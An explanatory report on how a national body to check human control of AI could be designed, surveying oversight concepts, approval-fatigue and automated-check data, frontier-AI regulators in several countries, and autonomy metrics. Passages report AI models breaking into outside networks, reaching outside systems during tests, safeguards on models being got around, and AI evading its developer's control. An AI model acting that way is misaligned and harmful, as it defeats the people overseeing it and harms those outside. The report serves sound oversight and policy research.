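# National bodies for checking that humans keep control of AI: how to design one, and what other regulators teach

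## What does human control over AI mean, and why might it stop being adequate?

Human control over an AI system is the ability of people to notice what the system is doing, understand it, decide what to do about it, and correct or stop it in time. People exercise that control through human oversight, meaning the staff, procedures and tools that an organisation sets aside for supervising the system. Older software made this fairly easy, since most programs did a narrow job and then waited for someone to use the result. AI agents plan a task, break it into steps and carry out the steps themselves, often with access to email, files and the internet. Their spread has led governments, researchers and some developers to ask whether the old ways of supervising still work, and whether a country needs a national institution to check. ("The body", here, means such an institution, whatever legal form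 a country gives it.)

### The four abilities

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives an office example that helps to separate the four abilities. The head of a research group hands her professional correspondence to an agent. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines low-priority requests and passes the rest to her, handling dozens of items an hour. Her correspondents include students, collaborators and journalists, and she can't tell all of them the same things. To extend the example, suppose the agent replies to a journalist and attaches a draft of unpublished results.

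To control that mistake, she must first notice it, which is unlikely if the message is one line in a log of three hundred. She must also understand it. The reply may look like ordinary courtesy until someone recognises the attachment, and unless she can find out why the agent attached it, she cannot tell a one-off error from one the agent will repeat with the next journalist. Then she must decide what to do, which takes the authority to overrule the agent and the willingness to do so after weeks of it being right. Finally, she must act in time. A stop command that takes effect in ten minutes is fast enough for a double-booked meeting but too slow for a leaked draft, because nobody can recall a file that a journalist has already opened.

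The EU's AI Act contains much the same list. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider of a high-risk system must supply it in a form that lets the people overseeing it detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state.

According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold: causal power (the means to change what happens), epistemic access (enough knowledge to see the risk), self-control, and fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) gives exhaustion and drunkenness as examples of what can deprive a supervisor of self-control. A supervisor who doesn't care to do the job properly lacks fitting intentions. How much knowledge or power is enough depends on the setting.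 In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They worry most about arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, which they call the illusion of human control.

### "Meaningful" human control

Concern about supervision in name only predates today's agents and comes largely from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving the strike. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British campaign group Article 36, called for a duty in international law to keep individual attacks under "meaningful human control". The group coined the phrase, according to Moyes's *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016). Article 36's briefing for diplomats later that year, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*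 (2013), illustrates why control must be "meaningful" with the example of a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, with no other information. That person is what engineers call "in the loop" but has no meaningful control over the attack.

The briefing also describes how a commander can keep some control without choosing each target. A sensor-fused weapon searches an area and strikes the first object that matches its settings, such as a particular heat signature. The commander does not choose the object, but decides where the weapon searches and knows roughly how long the search will last. If the area is small and the time short, the commander should know what else is there, such as a school bus, and can call off the attack. Diplomats are still arguing over how to turn the principle into rules. In November 2026 the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons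 agreed to spend two years drawing up an instrument, but did not settle whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

Philosophers have tried to define the phrase more exactly. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions, called tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. An image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies illustrates how a system can fail this test. It did well on new pictures, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The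 correspondence agent could fail in the same way. Perhaps it has withheld drafts from journalists only because they wrote from unfamiliar addresses. It would then make no mistakes with journalists until one wrote from a familiar address and it shared a draft it should have withheld.

Tracing means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who is in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon, so neither group meets both conditions. The same gap exists if a software company knows its system's limits but leaves responsibility for its use to a busy research head, who accepts it but overrates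 the system.

This account has two limits that matter for a regulator. First, a system can be under meaningful human control and still do wrong, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, so checking for control does not show that a system is good or lawful. Second, the theory does not specify whose reasons the system should track. For the correspondence agent, they could be those of the research head, her university or the legislature, and the regulator would have to decide which before it could test anything.

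### Why supervision that works today may not work tomorrow

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It grades autonomy by the user's role, which runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Capability is a separate property. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it has to ask before every action, and a program that can only do calculations has high autonomy if it does them all day unattended. Developers can therefore choose how much autonomy to allow, though every pause for approval takes time.

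Whether supervision is adequate depends on the system and the work it does. At 40 items an hour, the correspondence agent leaves someone who reviews every item 90 seconds for each and no time for other work. With ten such agents, the reviewer has nine seconds per item. Longer tasks are also harder to supervise, because errors can build on one another before anyone looks. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, has pointed out that agents can work on a problem for hours or days, and he said in *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, that more autonomy means less oversight.

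People's attention also declines as they review more requests. In August 2026, the developer Anthropic replaced step-by-step human approval with an automated check as the default in Claude Code, its programming agent, and explained why in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users had been approving 97% of the agent's requests. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent, and at one point in each session the text of a request changed to a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers may have been more careless than real users because they had no project of their own at stake. But that hardly explains the decline over a session,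 since the stakes were equally low at the start.

If an agent takes *N* actions, of which a share *p* is dangerous, and the supervisor catches a share *c* of the dangerous ones, then *N* × *p* × (1 − *c*) dangerous actions get through. If a good supervisor's catch rate falls from 95% to 50% when the number of actions rises tenfold, the number of dangerous actions getting through rises a hundredfold, because the share missed also rises tenfold. With supervisors as inattentive as the testers in the study, nearly all of the increase comes from volume, because a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% would on its own add only about a seventh to what gets through.

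More time or more staff would fix some of this, but neither helps when the supervisor cannot judge the work. The research head can tell whether a letter to a student is good, but if the agent starts writing statistical code that is beyond her, she can read every line and still not know whether it is right. This seems to be the hardest problem, and it grows as models become more capable. Nat Purser, from an institute that favours compulsory audits of AI developers, said in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do.

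Baum and colleagues argue that reviewing an agent's every action defeats the purpose of having one, and that looking only at overall patterns is too coarse. They would add "anticipatory oversight", in which the user sets rules and limits before the agent starts, including when it must hand a matter back, then inspects the logs afterwards and revises the rules. The research head might forbid attachments to journalists, for example, much as the commander fixes a small area and a short time. The weakness is that somebody has to think of each rule, because an agent does not reliably pick up unspoken norms as a new human assistant does from colleagues. Anthropic's figures give the idea some support. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them and only 3% of single requests, although people reject plans for many reasons besides danger.

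Automated checks are another option, and by Anthropic's numbers they work better than tired humans. But people then keep control only if someone knows how often the software misses things. When the safety company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's check with cases designed to defeat it, the miss rate was 12% before improvements and 7% after.

The stakes are highest with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Developers often use these internally before releasing them, or without releasing them at all, and outsiders can't easily see this use. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do so every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule (Mayer Brown, 2025). The law's catastrophic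 risks include AI activity that evades the control of its developer or user, if this could contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The extreme case is usually called loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop a system in time to prevent serious harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) suggests that this would more likely happen gradually than overnight.

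### What kind of body?

A national body for checking human control of AI would have three tasks. It would track what AI systems can do and how much people leave to them. It would test whether the people in charge can still notice, understand, decide and act in time, and it would secure compliance when they cannot. Countries already have several kinds of institution that do parts of this work in other fields.

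| Type of body | What it does | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring body | Gathers and publishes information, without power to give binding orders | US Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Standards body | Writes technical specifications, voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory | International Organization for Standardization |
| Regulator | Sets or enforces binding rules | US Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground aircraft |
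| Self-regulatory organisation (SRO) | Makes and enforces rules for the industry that funds it, under a government agency's supervision | Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, for US brokers |
| Accident investigator | Establishes causes and recommends changes, leaving orders to others | US National Transportation Safety Board |

Proposals for AI differ mostly in how much power they would give a national body to compel compliance. In DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, Antonio Krüger, head of the German research centre, called for a national institute to monitor AI and advise the government. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) goes further, proposing that a US federal body evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend safeguards, but have no power to approve or block the models. ControlAI's campaign brief, *A New Regulator for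 Advanced AI Systems*, calls for licences, prohibitions and the power to order a shutdown.

### Whether a public body is necessary

The basic argument for a national body is that developers judge their own work. A company that tests its own model chooses the tests and the pass mark, and it loses money if the release is delayed. Much of the possible harm falls on people who never dealt with the company, such as the owners of outside networks that AI models broke into during 2026. OpenAI itself holds that no single lab should decide the pace of AI development. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) adds that researchers in the field had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives alone did not prevent them.

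Opponents reply that existing law and companies' self-interest are enough. Courts can apply contract and negligence law to a company that uses an AI agent, much as humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons without a special treaty. Unsafe products also lose customers, and the same Singapore document describes safety and risk as a leading bottleneck to AI adoption. Anthropic, for example, found that Claude Code's approval prompts worked badly, paid outsiders to attack their replacement, and published figures that reflected poorly on the old design. President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" of this sort, and AP reports that in September 2026 the heads of six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord with him. He sees the industry as critical to global competition and has resisted measures that might slow it.

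A developer's self-interest probably works best as a safeguard when customers would notice the failure, as a programmer would notice deleted files. It works less well when the failure harms other people, or when the model is used only inside the company that built it. Courts mostly act after the harm, and a claimant needs evidence of what the system did, much of which is in the developer's records. These are good reasons to have an institution that can inspect developers' systems and records. They are weaker reasons to let it stop a release, a power that would also let a slow or badly informed official delay a safe model.

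## Which bodies watch advanced AI today, and what are they allowed to do?

As of December 2026, the public bodies that know frontier models best have almost no power over the companies that make them. British and American testers see many models before release, but only because developers choose to show them. The European Union's AI Office can demand access and impose fines, but it has had those powers only since August. The most forceful act by any Western government this year was an American order in June that led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models. The order relied on export-control law, which was not written for AI models.

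### The United Kingdom

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in 2023, is a research organisation inside a government department. No statute sets out its duties or gives it powers. It tests leading models before public release, briefs ministers and allied governments on what the models can do, and has more than £15 million for research grants. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story published by WSOC-TV, puts AISI's annual budget at roughly $80 million and its American equivalent's at about $10 million.

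*Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, by Ritchie, points out that AISI can't make a company hand over a model. If AISI finds a serious danger, it can only advise the developer to fix it and warn the government. Ritchie wants a regulator that makes testing before release compulsory, partly from doubt that voluntary access will last. Companies now have a reason to share their models because AISI gives them a useful free service. But once AISI has told a company about a new danger, someone the model harms could use the company's knowledge of it in a negligence claim, so companies may have less reason to share as models become more dangerous. This is a prediction, and the large developers have mostly kept sharing.

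AISI's access to US models also depends on the US government. The June order required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's two models. In October, ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that AISI had "once again" received major US models before release, which suggests that its access had been interrupted.

Britain has no law specifically on frontier models, and leaves AI to the regulators of the sectors where people use it. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but the government has yet to bring them in. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in October 2026 that the government would legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told ITPro that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation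 on developers. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. He called for international agreement on four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks, independent experts check how developers manage them, and AI stays out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asks companies to be transparent and offers them AISI's help with evaluation, but he does not require either. The bill the government has promised to pass covers cyber security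 and puts duties on essential services, data centres and IT suppliers. The Budget's extra £500 million covers cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, as well as testing frontier AI.

Burnham was drawing on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). They believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This is probably as close as any government body has come to judging whether human control is sufficient. But it concerns the direction of the whole field, and no law requires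 AISI to repeat the judgement next year or ministers to answer it.

### The United States: testing by agreement

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In September, the Trump administration told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and it now calls CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

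CAISI also works by agreement with developers. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements let officials test models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can find out what a model can do even where the public version would refuse.

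Sources disagree about CAISI's budget. Slides that NIST (2026) prepared for its advisory committee in June show a plan to raise it from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, while the think tank IFP puts the operating budget at $15 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, whose bill would give the centre a basis in statute, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop. Even the planned $28 million is well below AISI's current budget.

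IFP describes CAISI as the US government's main hub for tracking advanced AI. In March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the US economy, winning foreign acceptance of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. None of these is about whether people can control the systems. Work on secure deployment could include human control, but nothing requires CAISI to work on it.

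The public may also learn less about what CAISI finds. In a June letter, Senator Budd cited press reports that the administration had directed CAISI to stop publishing its test results (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd, a Republican who supports the administration's security aims, asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing where possible.

### The June order and the Anthropic models

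President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, gave security agencies the leading role in assessing new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

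The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The order did not define a covered model or add any money. The test also measures only cyber capabilities, which is a problem for human control. The NSA would have no reason under this order to examine a model that was poor at hacking but could run a company's finances for days with nobody able to follow what it was doing.

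The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that in mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework does not cover open models, which anyone can download and run, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

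Ten days after ruling out compulsory licensing in the order, the administration imposed a licence requirement on one company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic on 12 June, requiring a licence before any foreign person could access its Mythos and Fable models. A US company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers could get round the safeguards on Anthropic's models and reach their full hacking abilities. The requirement applied worldwide, and even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

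A second letter, on 26 June, let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). According to DW, one of the conditions was that Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

Parts of the legal basis were weak. The department relied on its power to put interim controls on emerging technologies, and on rules meant to keep goods from foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying those rules to every foreign person, regardless of country. The department had itself told companies in three advisory opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which implies that legislators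 thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada went to court. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order, so outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's description of it.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request, and got clearance for a wide launch in July. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, argues that the two episodes amount to a licensing system without a statute. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, similarly complains that there is no published threshold for when a company has failed and that the executive need not explain its decisions. Two cases are not much evidence of a system, and OpenAI agreed to a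 request. But a company that has watched a competitor lose its best products for over two weeks will find the next request hard to refuse, particularly as Emil Michael, a senior official, has said the government would probably use export controls again against a company that did not "cooperate".

The episode shows that the US government can take a model off the market within hours. It acted because people might misuse the models for hacking, and it did not have to show that anyone had lost control of them.

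### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, they agreed that developers of frontier models should have four layers of control:

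1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the aims its developers intend) during training and use, and that keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

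The first layer addresses human control more directly than anything in the June order. It responds to incidents in which models from three signatories reached outside systems during tests. Trump called the Accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirement. The auditor's reports go to the company's own board, and Cato found it unclear which agency, if any, judges whether companies keep their commitments. Microsoft, which lets CAISI test its models, did not sign.

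In early December, the companies agreed on the Accord's first deadlines with the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and will aim to have held a meeting of its board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline without a completed audit. Its auditor may also start work a month before there are any standards to audit against.

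Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) adds that the Force has 120 days from its announcement on 4 October to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which makes the report due around 1 February. The Accord leaves open the possibility of its measures becoming law "over time".

### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, only the European Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. Since August 2025, all developers of such models have had to document them. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks and secure the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

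The office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents and, if these aren't enough, evaluate the model itself, with outside experts and access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the developer to comply or reduce a risk, and in serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No other body in the West has such a full set of statutory powers over frontier models, though the office has had little time to use them.

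The voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess. The others are weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. When the AI Office checks a signatory's work, it therefore has grounds to ask how the company would notice and stop a model that was escaping supervision. But the AI Office judges how the company handles the risk, and has no separate duty to determine whether human control is sufficient.

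The office also needs more capacity to do its own testing. The Commission has said the office has more than 125 staff, whose work includes promoting AI as well as policing it. A centre for evaluating advanced models should open in 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), but it will focus on cybersecurity.

The Act's explicit human oversight requirement is in a different part of the law, Article 14, which covers high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or controls safety equipment. The provider must make oversight possible, and Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. If a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric data, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing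 and border control.

Each member state appoints market surveillance authorities, which will enforce most of these rules. They can demand documents, test systems, order corrections and take a system off the market. But for most of the listed uses, providers assess their own compliance before sale, so an official may see a system only after something has gone wrong.

None of this applies yet. Most of the high-risk duties were to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had argued that companies could not comply before the technical standards were ready. That is a fair reason, but the delay leaves Europe's most detailed rule on human oversight without force for at least another year, while companies are handing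 more work to AI agents.

### California, New York and Illinois

Congress is considering several bills on frontier AI but has passed none, while three states have passed their own laws. The main duties in these laws fall on "large frontier developers", which California and Illinois define as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as leaving risk management to the companies, which have most of the expertise, while giving public bodies the means to verify the companies' claims. The approach is meant to produce evidence for later rules, because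 acting too early could entrench bad policies and waiting could leave people exposed. The paper presents the law as a first step and recommends that California build its capacity for evaluation and prepare for AI that automates its own development. In October the state added laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. It imposes similar duties and creates an office to assess large developers and publish annual reports. The office is in the state's Department of Financial Services, which normally supervises banks and insurers.

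Illinois goes further than any other state. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement with the emergency management agency. Once it has filed, it does not need approval for individual models. From 2028 it must also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year, which no other state requires. The auditor checks whether the company meets the Act's requirements for the framework, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards and responses to incidents. The audit would cover human control only as far as the framework did.

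### Other countries

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires human supervision of "high-impact" systems, such as those in healthcare and hiring. The science ministry can investigate, order corrections and impose fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), though it has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any. Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government investigate harmful uses and give guidance, but it sets no penalties. Both countries have AI safety institutes that do research and evaluation.

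Chinese regulators have stronger powers. A company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, which can have a service suspended. The assessment mostly covers what the service might output, including political content, and deals much less with whether people can supervise an agent.

Australia relied on voluntary standards until July 2026, when the prime minister announced compulsory ones and a new Office of AI in his department to coordinate them. Legislation is expected in 2027. Malaysia has consulted on creating a Central AI Authority, which would be closer to a single national body. It would maintain a risk framework, investigate incidents and enforce rules.

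### Powers and duties compared

In the last column of the table, "partly" means that a body enforces some rule about human control but has no duty to judge whether control is sufficient overall.

| Body | Tracks AI developments | Tests models | Can compel developers | Duty to judge human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Yes, by agreement | No | No |
| US CAISI | Yes | Yes, by agreement | No | No |
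| US National Security Agency, under the June order | Cyber capabilities | Yes, by agreement | No | No |
| US Commerce Department | Through CAISI | Through CAISI | Yes, through export controls | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes, with limited capacity | Yes: access, changes, withdrawal, fines | Partly |
| EU national authorities | Systems on the market | Yes, when investigating | Yes: corrections, withdrawal, fines | Partly, from December 2027 |
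| California emergency services office and attorney general | Company reports | No | Disclosure and reporting, through penalties | No |
| New York financial services office, from 2027 | Yes | No | Disclosure and reporting | No |
| Illinois emergency management agency, from 2027 | Company filings | No; private audits from 2028 | Filing, before a developer may operate | No |
| South Korean science ministry | Yes | Through its safety institute | Yes: corrections, small fines | Partly |
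| Japanese government | Yes | Through its safety institute | No | No |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes | Reviews assessments before launch | Yes: registration, suspension | No |
| Australian Office of AI | Coordinates new standards | No | Not before legislation in 2027 | No |

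## What should the body keep track of?

No public body yet has a duty to judge whether people have enough control over AI overall, so nobody has had to decide which figures to use. The body would need to track both how much AI systems do without people and how much supervision people can still give, because more autonomy is a problem only if supervision doesn't keep up. Researchers and companies now publish a lot about what AI can do alone but very little about who supervises it. Incident reports would also help, but they come only after control has weakened.

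### The length of tasks AI can finish

The best-known measure of autonomy is the time horizon, devised by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The curve has the form

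P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the agent has an even chance. The horizon therefore measures how difficult a task the agent can manage. It does not measure how long the agent works, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

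METR published its newest results on 20 November in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, lies between METR's (2026) January estimates of 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024.

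The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. As of January, METR had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. A blogger reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction (ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*), so a reported horizon of 40 hours could be anything from 17 to 92 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

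A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than most work. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI gave six leading models some of its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses Google's and OpenAI's own data to argue that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

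The contrast is smaller at a lower success rate. In October, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Tasks of that length are still at least ten times shorter than a working week. The body would need benchmarks for early warning of what companies may soon delegate, and workplace data to track what they delegate already. A low success rate should not reassure the body about human control, because somebody has to catch the failures.

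### Time unattended and approvals

How long agents actually run without a person is a separate question. In a February 2026 study of how people use Claude Code, Anthropic found that the agent typically worked for about 45 seconds without interruption. But the longest 0.1% of stretches had nearly doubled in length in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that some had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

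These figures are ten months old and cover one company's product. They also don't show how often people approve a request without reading it. The best evidence on that is still Anthropic's later experiment, in which most testers let a plainly dangerous command through. Approval rates have been less informative about Claude Code since Anthropic made automated checking the default in August, so the body should now track the share of dangerous actions that the automated check misses.

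### How much of AI research AI does

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors, matters for control because each new model leaves less time to check the next. The simplest measure is the share of code that AI writes. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI wrote over a quarter of new code at Google in 2024. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive expected AI to be writing essentially all code within a year. But this measure can't show any further change once it reaches 100%, and it doesn't show who decided what to build. OpenAI provides a more informative breakdown by type of work. Its agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 35% of those that involved launching one.

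The speed of progress is a more direct measure. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Anthropic combines its models' benchmark scores into an index, and since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

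Doubling the overall pace takes far more than a doubling of researchers' output, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Capability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. If compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to make up the difference. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the rate of discovery is the square root of the product of labour and experimental compute, and compute stays on its old path, labour must rise four to nine times (the square of two to three). Cotra raises this to about ten, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

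In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity gain at about twelve times. The agreement with Cotra's result is weaker evidence than it seems. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and cited research showing that people answer such questions badly. Cotra's result also depends on giving labour and compute equal weight. If labour counted for a third, the same reasoning would require a gain of 8 to 27 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. A regulator would do better to track the overall pace of progress.

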